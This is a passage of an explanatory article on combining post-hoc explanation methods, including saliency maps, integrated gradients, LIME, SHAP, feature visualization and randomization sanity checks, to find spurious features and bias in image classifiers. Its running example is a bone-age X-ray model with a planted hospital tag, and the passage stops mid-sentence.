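# Combining post-hoc explanation methods to detect bias and error in machine learning models

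## What the explanation methods show and what an audit asks of them

Post-hoc explanation methods describe how a trained machine learning model behaves, without changing the model. Most of them produce a *feature attribution*, a score for each input feature's part in one output, where a feature might be a pixel, a word or a column in a table. Another family synthesizes images that strongly activate some part of a neural network, a model that passes its input through many layers of simple numerical units. Auditors use both kinds to look for faults that accuracy figures don't reveal, and they seldom use only one method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with such tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 reported using several methods on the same prediction almost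 every time.

People often combine explanation methods in the hope that several together are more reliable than one. This is hard to assess as stated because the methods compute quite different things and "reliable" has more than one meaning in this literature.

### A classifier that may rely on a hospital tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained neural networks to sort X-ray images of children's hands into five age classes, from infancy to post-puberty. A radiologist judges age from the finger joints, the wrist and the ends of the forearm bones. The researchers added a small "MGH" text tag, like those hospitals leave on X-rays, to the training images of the pre-puberty class. The tag is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the class but has nothing to do with bone age.

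They then tested whether the network had learned to rely on the tag. They added the tag to untagged images that the network put in other classes, and measured how often its prediction switched to pre-puberty. They counted a network as spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and every artificial signal they tried. They therefore knew the right answer before running any explanation method, which an auditor in the field never does.

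The problem also occurs without an artificial tag. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that a network could identify the hospital system from a chest X-ray alone for more than 99.9% of the images from two large systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system, Mount Sinai, and in 1.2% of those from the other, the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital system alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.861, where AUC is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia ranks above a random patient without it. A pneumonia network trained on both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them but only 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. To test whether the unequal rates mattered, the researchers resampled the data so that the two systems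 differed only in their pneumonia rates. A tenfold difference improved results on images from those systems but not on images from Indiana, as one would expect if the network were using the hospital system to predict pneumonia.

Suppose an auditor receives the bone-age classifier and isn't told about the tags. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, with the same tag on the same class, accuracy will look excellent.

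### Saliency maps: where in the image

A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap. The simplest one uses the gradient. An image classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and outputs the class with the highest score; the map is the derivative of one such score with respect to every pixel,

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Each entry gives the rate at which the pre-puberty score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the bright entries cluster on the letters "MGH", the auditor has reason to suspect that the model uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the map has to explain the class that the tag predicts, so a map for "late puberty" is the wrong one to check.

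Raw gradient maps are speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested a reason: they moved from one image to another that looked identical to a person, and the derivative for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. Their remedy is to average the maps of many noisy copies of the image,

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

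"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well, and that averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies of the image changed the maps little. These results were judged by eye because there was no ground truth, so they show that the maps look more coherent, but not whether the maps describe the network better.

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that affected the output, and averaging over nearby copies does not necessarily fix this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 changed the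 output from 0 to 1. A tag could likewise affect the output so strongly that making it slightly brighter changes nothing.

Their method, *integrated gradients*, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal (for images, usually a black one) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

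In the toy network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all the pixels add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. An auditor can therefore add up the attributions of the tag's pixels and state how much of the score they account for, relative to the black image.

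Experiments on planted faults often use two variants. *Guided backpropagation* computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes backwards through the ReLU units, which produces very sharp images. *Class activation maps*, in their basic form, use no gradient. Zech and colleagues made theirs by computing the score for each hospital system separately in every cell of their network's last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid. Their examples of influential regions included the laterality labels, which mark left and right on a film.

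### Feature visualization: what pattern

All the maps above start from a particular patient's image. Feature visualization starts from none. Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe its results as idealized examples of what a network, or a part of it, responds to. One picks a target (a single neuron, a channel of neurons that share the same weights, or the output for a class) and searches for the image that activates it most:

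$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big].$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation of the target, $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The search usually begins with random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time in the direction that raises the total.

The legibility of the picture depends partly on the network and partly on the penalty, or *regularizer*, $R$ that a person chose. Neurons in trained networks respond strongly to stripes and other very small patterns, often too fine for a person to see, as Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* notes, and a search without a regularizer finds these patterns. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists the usual countermeasures: shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step, penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or confining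 the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularizers because the earlier pictures were hard to recognize.

For the bone-age classifier, the auditor would visualize the pre-puberty output and perhaps some channels in the later layers. Shapes that look like capital letters rather than growth plates would be suspicious. The visualization does not show where a pattern appears in a patient's image or how much it contributed to any diagnosis.

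### LIME and Shapley values: how much each feature contributes

*Model-agnostic attribution* requires only the ability to feed the model inputs and record its outputs. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It relies on the idea that even a complicated function is roughly a straight line near a single point.

For an image it works as follows. An algorithm cuts the radiograph into *super-pixels*, contiguous patches of similar colour. LIME produces many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the model's output for every copy. It then fits a simple model $g$ to these outputs, typically a weighted sum with one weight per patch, by minimizing

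$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches the copy kept. Copies closer to the original, as measured by the distance $D$, count for more. The term $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short, for instance by allowing at most ten patches. The weight on the patch that holds the tag is LIME's estimate of how much the tag contributes.

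Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Write $v(S)$ for the output one expects from the model when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

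With two features, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Here the features are the bones and the tag in the radiograph. Using invented numbers, the model's probability for pre-puberty is 0.20 with neither, 0.30 with the bones alone, 0.70 with the tag alone and 0.90 with both.

| Order of revealing | Bones add | Tag adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bones, then tag | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
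| Tag, then bones | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The two values sum to 0.70, the difference between the starting point of 0.20 and the prediction of 0.90. The tag accounts for more than three quarters of that difference.

An exact calculation needs $v$ for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a way round this. LIME's weighted regression returns Shapley values if one drops $\Omega$ and replaces the distance-based weights with

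$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ the number that a copy keeps. They called the method KernelSHAP. The weights are very lopsided: with 15 features, a copy that keeps just one has a weight of 1/15, and a copy that keeps seven has 1/25,740. Copies that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing dominate, whereas LIME favours only those that keep nearly everything.

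That difference produces two different sets of numbers, both correctly calculated. When LIME's weighted sum is fitted to the four invented probabilities with almost no weight on the copy that has lost both features, the tag gets 0.60 and the bones 0.20. These are what each feature contributes when the other is already present, and they add up to 0.80, more than the change they are supposed to explain.

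Careful axiomatic work does not remove the choice either. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with both inputs moving from a baseline of zero to $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients assign the whole change to $x_1$, the input that held the output down, while Shapley values assign half to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and the researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, shows that several different lists of axioms single out integrated gradients, but each list fixes in advance the class of methods allowed and the path from baseline to input. When attributions are compared, two methods can therefore differ because they measure different things about the same model.

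### The faults an audit looks for

The fault in the hospital-tag case is reliance on a spurious feature. Deciding that a feature is spurious takes knowledge of the subject as well as the model, as Adebayo and colleagues stress, because nothing in a network marks a tag as clinically irrelevant. Accuracy on held-out data can be higher for a model that relies more on spurious features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94.0% on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, almost all of them about atheism. Its accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about religion from other sources. A version with many such words removed scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%.

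A model can also treat one group of people worse than another. For example, the bone-age network might make larger errors on girls' hands than on boys', even when there is no tag in the image. No single heatmap can show this, because it is a difference between rates over many patients. The auditor has to compare outputs, and then perhaps explanations, across groups. With tabular data, a column for sex or race may have its own attribution, which makes bias look easier to detect than it is. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, warn that both SHAP and LIME can produce explanations of a biased classifier that do not show the bias.

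An audit may also examine a single wrong prediction, here a teenager's hand classed as pre-pubertal. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and an audit benefits from the same distinction. The explanation of one error may show that the model relied on the tag, which would matter for every patient, or it may equally reveal a peculiarity of that one film.

### Detecting an unknown fault, confirming a suspected one

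An auditor who already suspects the tag can check for it fairly simply. She collects images that carry it, computes maps for the pre-puberty class, and checks whether they highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely such maps resemble an ideal map that marks only the tag. They used a visual similarity index on which two unrelated images score close to zero. On the bone-age task, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients averaged 0.65 to 0.67, and guided backpropagation averaged 0.81, which are moderate to high scores by their own rule of thumb.

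If she does not suspect the tag, she may never open an image that has one, or may overlook it if she does. To imitate this situation, the researchers took images with no tag and compared the maps from the spurious network with those from a normal one. They concluded that the maps gave no usable warning. The figures are slightly less clear-cut. For three of the four methods the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the same rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But an auditor has no normal version of her model for comparison, and even if she had one, she could not infer a tag from a difference between two maps of an untagged hand.

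*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses this gap. The paper measures how much information explanations contain about whether a model relies on a spurious signal, known beforehand or not, and finds a significant amount. People may still fail to use that information, and the human evidence suggests that they mostly do. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not been warned about spurious signals, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with explanations and 4 without, so explanations raised some doubt but did not lead to rejection. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. TCAV scores how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies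 through example images, so the user has to think of the spurious signal first.

An earlier experiment looks more encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken courses in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The two results can be reconciled. The ten images included a husky on snow and a wolf without it, both misclassified, whereas an auditor facing an unknown fault would have to find such revealing cases herself. Snow is also easy to notice when the explanation image shows nothing else.

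### Three meanings of "more reliable" and two of "combining"

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents what the model does on a given input. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on classifiers of product reviews, which they restricted to at most ten words per text so that the words that mattered were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness on models that can't be checked this way. An explanation that is faithful to a model can still be wrong about the world. Salih and colleagues trained four models to recognize people who had had a heart attack, with comparable accuracy, and SHAP ranked body mass index third of ten features in one model and last in two others. The models may have used it differently.

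An explanation is *stable* if it stays nearly the same after a small change: noise in the input, a duplicated feature, a round of retraining or a mild shift in the data. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) calls this property "reliability" and measures it with the index $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the explanation before and after such a change. The paper rightly presents the index as a complement to faithfulness rather than a replacement, because a method that highlighted the top left corner of every radiograph, whatever the model, would have $\Delta=0$ and a perfect score.

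An auditor wants an explanation that is *useful for finding faults*, one that helps her catch more of the existing faults and raise few *false alarms* about faults that do not exist. Faithfulness helps but does not guarantee this. Even a perfectly faithful map contains no information about tags if the hand it shows has no tag. A crude map that is wrong about most pixels can still lead her to the right corner of the film.

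The term "combining" needs the same care. One way to combine methods is to read different kinds of output side by side. The auditor sees letter-like shapes in a feature visualization, looks for images with lettering, and finds a saliency map that is bright on the tag and a large LIME weight on the same patch. These outputs cannot be averaged, since one is a synthetic picture and another is a list of weights. The auditor has to combine them using her own judgment, and any benefit depends on what she notices.

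The other practice is *merging*, which means computing one explanation from several that have the same form, for example by averaging five attribution maps of the same radiograph pixel by pixel. A program combines the maps, and anyone can repeat the process. The program must first rescale them, because a gradient is a rate of change per unit of brightness and a Shapley value is a share of the score. SmoothGrad also averages maps, but they all come from one method applied to noisy copies of the image, so it cannot cancel an error that appears in the gradient of every copy. Merging maps from different methods might cancel that error if the methods do not all share it.

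## Choosing methods whose weaknesses differ

An auditor who adds a second explanation method hopes that it will catch faults the first one misses. Write $A$ for the event that the first method misses a given fault and $B$ for the event that the second does. The chance that both miss it is

$$P(A\cap B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A).$$

Suppose two methods each miss 30% of faults. If their failures are independent, 9% of faults escape both. If the second method misses 90% of the faults that the first misses, 27% escape both, and the auditor has doubled her work to catch three more faults in a hundred. The benefit of adding the second method depends on $P(B\mid A)$, the probability that it misses a fault the first has missed, and she can't calculate this from each method's individual miss rate.

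Measuring directly whether methods have different weaknesses would require many models with deliberately planted faults, which auditors rarely have. But an auditor can get a fair idea beforehand by looking at which variations of the input each method feeds to the model and how it uses the model's outputs.

### Eight methods, one formula

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common attribution methods all solve the same kind of problem. Each replaces the complicated model $f$ by a simple model $g$, here a weighted sum of the features, that imitates $f$ as closely as possible on variations of the input $x_0$:

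$$g^{*}=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the set of simple models allowed, $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and $\mathcal Z$ is the distribution of those changes, which the paper calls the *neighbourhood*. The *loss* $\ell$ penalizes any mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The weights of $g^{*}$ are the explanation. The eight methods differ only in neighbourhood and loss.

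SmoothGrad's neighbourhood consists of copies of the image with Gaussian noise added, and its loss compares gradients. A weighted sum $w\cdot x$ has the gradient $w$ everywhere, so with $n$ noisy copies the task is to find the $w$ that minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla f(x_0+\xi_k)-w\big\|^2.$$

The solution is the average of the $n$ gradients, which is the SmoothGrad map.

For KernelSHAP and LIME, $\xi$ is the list of features to keep, and the loss is the squared difference between the outputs of $f$ and $g$. The two methods use different weights, given in the previous section, which determine how often each list occurs. *Occlusion*, which covers one patch at a time and records how far the output falls, also fits the formula.

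The remaining four are variations on these. As SmoothGrad's noise approaches zero, its map becomes the plain gradient. Integrated gradients with a black baseline comes from dimming the whole image by a random factor between 0 and 1 and matching gradients. Keeping the factor close to 1 gives *gradient × input*, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. The last method, C-LIME, uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but compares outputs instead of gradients. Given enough copies, the two produce the same explanation, although an auditor who sorted methods by the access they need would put them in different families.

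Han and colleagues compared seven of the methods on 100 predictions of a small neural network that estimates life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country. The explanations formed two clusters. One contained the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The other contained LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although integrated gradients is usually counted as a gradient method.

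The clusters differ partly because their scores are in different units. For a model that is a weighted sum, methods in the first cluster return the weight $w_i$ and those in the second return $w_i x_i$. Take $f=3x_1+x_2$ at the input $(0.1,\,2)$. The gradient, which belongs to the first cluster, gives 3 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first. Methods in the second cluster give 0.3 and 2, so $x_2$ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the first reflects the effect of small changes to a feature and the second reflects the effect of removing it. An auditor therefore learns more from one method in each cluster than from two in the same cluster. However, a network this small, on tabular data, is weak evidence of how the methods would cluster on radiographs.

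*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists further equivalences. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, reduces in one basic version to gradient × input if the network uses ReLU units and no constant terms. The survey also concludes that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share choices such as baseline and neighbourhood. Methods with nothing in common may disagree for reasons unrelated to the model, though using two that share everything is redundant. An auditor looking for leads can accept this because she will check each lead anyway, but it is an obstacle if she wants to know which of two maps is correct.

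### The "no free lunch" theorem

The same framework yields a limit on any single explanation. Let

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_{x}\,\ell(f,g,0,x)$$

be the worst error, over all possible inputs, of the best simple model. Suppose an explanation's loss never exceeds some small $\epsilon$ on its own neighbourhood. Han and colleagues proved that there is always another neighbourhood of the same input on which its largest loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. The proof finds the input where the explanation is most wrong and draws a line from $x_0$ to it; the points on that line are the second neighbourhood.

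The theorem holds for any type of model or data, but it is weaker than its name suggests. If the model is simple enough to belong to $\mathcal G$, then $d=0$ and the theorem holds trivially. Otherwise, the second neighbourhood may include an image unlike any radiograph, and the theorem guarantees only that the explanation fails at one or more points in that neighbourhood. No method can be best everywhere, but an auditor can't learn from the theorem whether LIME fails on images like hers, or whether SmoothGrad would make up for it.

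An experiment on the life-expectancy network is more useful for choosing between methods. The researchers either set the features that each method ranked lowest to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. If a method has ranked the features well, the prediction should barely change. The cluster around LIME did best with zeroing, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best with noise. A hospital tag is either on the film or not, so methods that remove features provide a more relevant test for it. For a fault such as reliance on slightly brighter exposures, the gradient might be the better choice.

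A gradient alone may give no information about the effect of removing a feature. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers a model that could be any polynomial. Some polynomial will match the model's output and gradient at one input while producing any chosen labels at any finite number of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if the model's gradients can be assumed to be bounded and to change smoothly, because a small enough step in a direction where the output rises must then raise it.

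Results on tabular data are also a reason not to pick a method by its reputation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a controlled benchmark, found that no attribution method was best in every setting, and it recommends choosing one by its measured fidelity to the model.

### Randomization tests

Guided backpropagation doesn't fit the formula. Neither does Grad-CAM, a class activation map that uses gradients to weight the channels of the last convolutional layer. The auditor has to rely on experiments for these methods.

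Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known experiments, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the other they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that stays the same throughout can't reflect what the network learned. The first test used Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and both tests used smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing.

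Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both kinds of map resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, and the paper counts both methods as passing. However, on one of its four similarity measures, Grad-CAM scored about as high as guided backpropagation for Inception v3.

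Maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. When the researchers kept the signs of the attributions, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of the bird remains visible regardless of what the network computes.

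The argument about integrated gradients began with the workshop version of the paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that random networks produced explanations much like those of trained ones. A reply by two of the method's inventors, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), attributed this similarity to ignoring signs and counting pixels whose attributions could not have changed. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline each of them gets an attribution of zero in any network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation, so two random positive vectors with half their entries zero in the same places already correlate at more than 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation settled at about 0.4, roughly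 what two random vectors give after multiplication by the same image. With signs kept, it was zero. The attributions therefore depend on the trained weights, but an auditor looking at an unsigned heatmap could still fail to tell a trained network from a random one.

Later critics also defended guided backpropagation. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a digit image contains one centred object, so a trained and an untrained network may both reasonably highlight it. They built images from two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one. The evidence is a set of example maps rather than a measured rate, but it shows that whether the method passes the sanity check depends on the task.

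Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients at predicting what happens when one replaces parts of an image with a blurred copy. Several of these researchers had developed LRP, just as Sundararajan and Taly had developed integrated gradients, but their two objections to the randomization test stand on their own. One concerns the similarity index SSIM, which contains the factor

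$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they look very different from each other and pass with excellent scores. The other objection is that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those layers ignore a patch of grass, everything above them must ignore it as well, and a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after.

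The criticisms undermine the use of the randomization test to rank methods, but a map that is truly independent of the model still fails as an explanation of it. Recent papers use the test more carefully. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs it without SSIM because structure from the input and the scale of the activations can persist after randomization and keep similarity scores misleadingly high. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains an Earth-system model, adds controls that compare random networks with one another and explanations with the raw input. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both did well in that study, whereas the 2018 result was split.

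For the bone-age classifier, it makes sense to run the test on the radiographs themselves. In the hospital-tag experiments, guided backpropagation produced the maps closest to the ideal when the researchers knew where the tag was. But a map that traces edges would also highlight a tag that the network ignores. The auditor can randomize the weights in every layer of a copy of the network and recompute the map. If the tag's letters are just as bright in the new map, their brightness is not evidence that the trained network uses them.

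An auditor of a text classifier can't assume that these results apply, because Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests whether a method tends to favour certain words or positions, partly by using artificial sequences of only full stops and commas. It traces such tendencies to the method, the type of model and even the random seed used in training. If two methods both favour the opening words of every text, their agreement that an opening word matters is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

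### How far feature visualization can be trusted

Feature visualization does not explain a particular input, so its weaknesses are different. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes a visualization the same way as a natural image of the same class. They made visualizations for the output units of an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1, fed them back in, and recorded the activations in each layer. They then compared these with the activations for natural images, using a similarity scale on which two natural images of the same class score 1 and natural images of different classes score 0.

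The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a visualization of "cat" resembled those for a cat photograph about as much as the activations for a pizza photograph did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a visualization may have odd colours or textures, but the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

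Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's most and least activating images can predict its response to other images. Suppose a user knows these two images and how strongly each activates the unit. If she guesses the midpoint of the two activations for every other image, her error is at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error, or guarantees that she can tell whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Such guarantees exist only under strong assumptions, such as that the unit is a linear function of a single input. However, this is a worst-case result about predicting every input, and an auditor who only wants a hint that lettering might matter needs much less.

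Synthetic feature visualizations helped people predict which photographs would activate a channel, but natural photographs helped more. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, with 10 and 23 participants. Each person saw reference images for one channel of Inception V1 and then chose which of two new photographs activated that channel strongly. In the first experiment, participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic references, where guessing would give 50%. With natural photographs that strongly activated the channel, they were right 92 ± 2% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In the second experiment, with a single reference image, they were right 65 ± 5% of the time with a synthetic image and 73 ± 4% with a natural one. Experts did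 no better than lay people.

The choice was easy because one photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. The natural reference images also came from the same collection as the two photographs, which may have helped. Even so, an auditor who has suitable images should look at the most activating ones before turning to synthetic pictures.

Natural examples can only show patterns that occur in the auditor's own collection. If her films carry no tags, none of the examples will either. Feature visualization uses no films, so it could in principle produce letters anyway. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other methods such as natural examples. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its accuracy barely changes.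 An auditor should therefore be wary of relying on visualizations of a model that somebody else trained.

### Three methods for the bone-age classifier

The table sorts the methods by what each fails to show, because that is the best available way to judge whether two of them will fail together.

| Family | Access needed | Data needed | What it cannot show | Who shares the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
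| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Gradients | One image | The effect of removing a cue, if small changes to it no longer alter the output | C-LIME, guided backpropagation |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Gradients | One image; a baseline for integrated gradients | A cue with the same value as the baseline, such as a black mark on a black baseline | LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, if they fill patches with that value |
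| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Outputs only | One image, a division into patches, a filler colour | Behaviour on realistic images, since patched copies look artificial; detail within a patch | Integrated gradients (artificial images); class activation maps (detail) |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients and ReLU units | One image | Whether the network uses an edge or the image merely contains it | Guided Grad-CAM; partly, unsigned maps of integrated gradients |
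| Class activation maps, Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer; gradients for Grad-CAM | One image | Detail finer than that layer's grid | LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion with large patches |
| Feature visualization | Gradients | None | Where a pattern occurs in a given image and how much it contributes | Natural examples, on the size of the contribution |
| Natural examples | Activations | A large collection | Patterns missing from the collection | All the attribution methods |

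Suppose the auditor has full access to the bone-age network and a few hundred films, but has looked at only some of them. Feature visualization of the pre-puberty output is a reasonable first choice, because it is the only method in the table that doesn't need a tagged film. She would view the generated pictures next to the films that activate the same output most strongly.

SmoothGrad can be the second method. It shows pixel-level detail, so it can separate letters from the bone beside them. Its main weakness is that it can miss a tag whose effect on the output has already levelled off.

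The third method should cover that case, and removal methods are the obvious candidates, but they are not interchangeable. Suppose a film has two copies of the tag, and either is enough to raise the probability of pre-puberty from 0.20 to 0.90. Occlusion gives both tags a score of zero, because it covers one at a time and the other keeps the probability at 0.90. SmoothGrad may also show nothing, because the output is flat. KernelSHAP includes copies of the film with both tags removed. Whichever tag is restored first adds 0.70 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.35. KernelSHAP is therefore a better partner for SmoothGrad than occlusion is, even though occlusion seems to differ from SmoothGrad just as much.

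C-LIME is not worth adding as a fourth method because it doesn't provide an independent check on SmoothGrad. Although it needs only the model's outputs, it approximates the network on the same noisy copies and arrives at the same answer, except for sampling error. It also takes a lot of computation. For a film of 224 × 224 pixels, its regression has more than 50,000 weights to estimate and needs at least as many copies to have a unique solution.

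The choice is less clear for integrated gradients. They give the pixel-level detail that KernelSHAP's patches lack, and they can detect a tag that SmoothGrad misses because the model's output is flat around the image. But with a black baseline they cannot detect a black mark, and KernelSHAP misses it too if it fills removed patches with black. Filling the patches with grey avoids this shared weakness.

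## Running the methods together to find a fault

The auditor of the bone-age network now has feature visualizations, SmoothGrad maps and KernelSHAP weights, but still has to work out how they relate. Letter-like shapes in a visualization and a bright corner on a SmoothGrad map may reflect the same cue, but neither output shows that they do. The network might be responding to the brightness of the letters or to the edge of the plate in that corner.

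Researchers working on image classifiers have mostly connected the outputs of different explanation methods by attaching them all to the same unit inside the network. If a picture, a location and a contribution all belong to one channel, an analyst doesn't have to guess that they go together.

### Channels as the common unit

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues developed this idea in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), using the image classifier GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1. For each image, a layer of such a network computes one activation per channel at every position of a coarse grid.

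*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* first uses a feature visualization as an icon for each channel. This turns a list of activations, which means nothing to a person, into a row of pictures sorted by activation strength. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the row includes pictures that look like floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. The paper calls this pairing of activations with pictures a *semantic dictionary*.

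The icons show what the network detected, but not whether it mattered for the prediction. To find that out, they estimated each channel's contribution to a class score $S_c$ as

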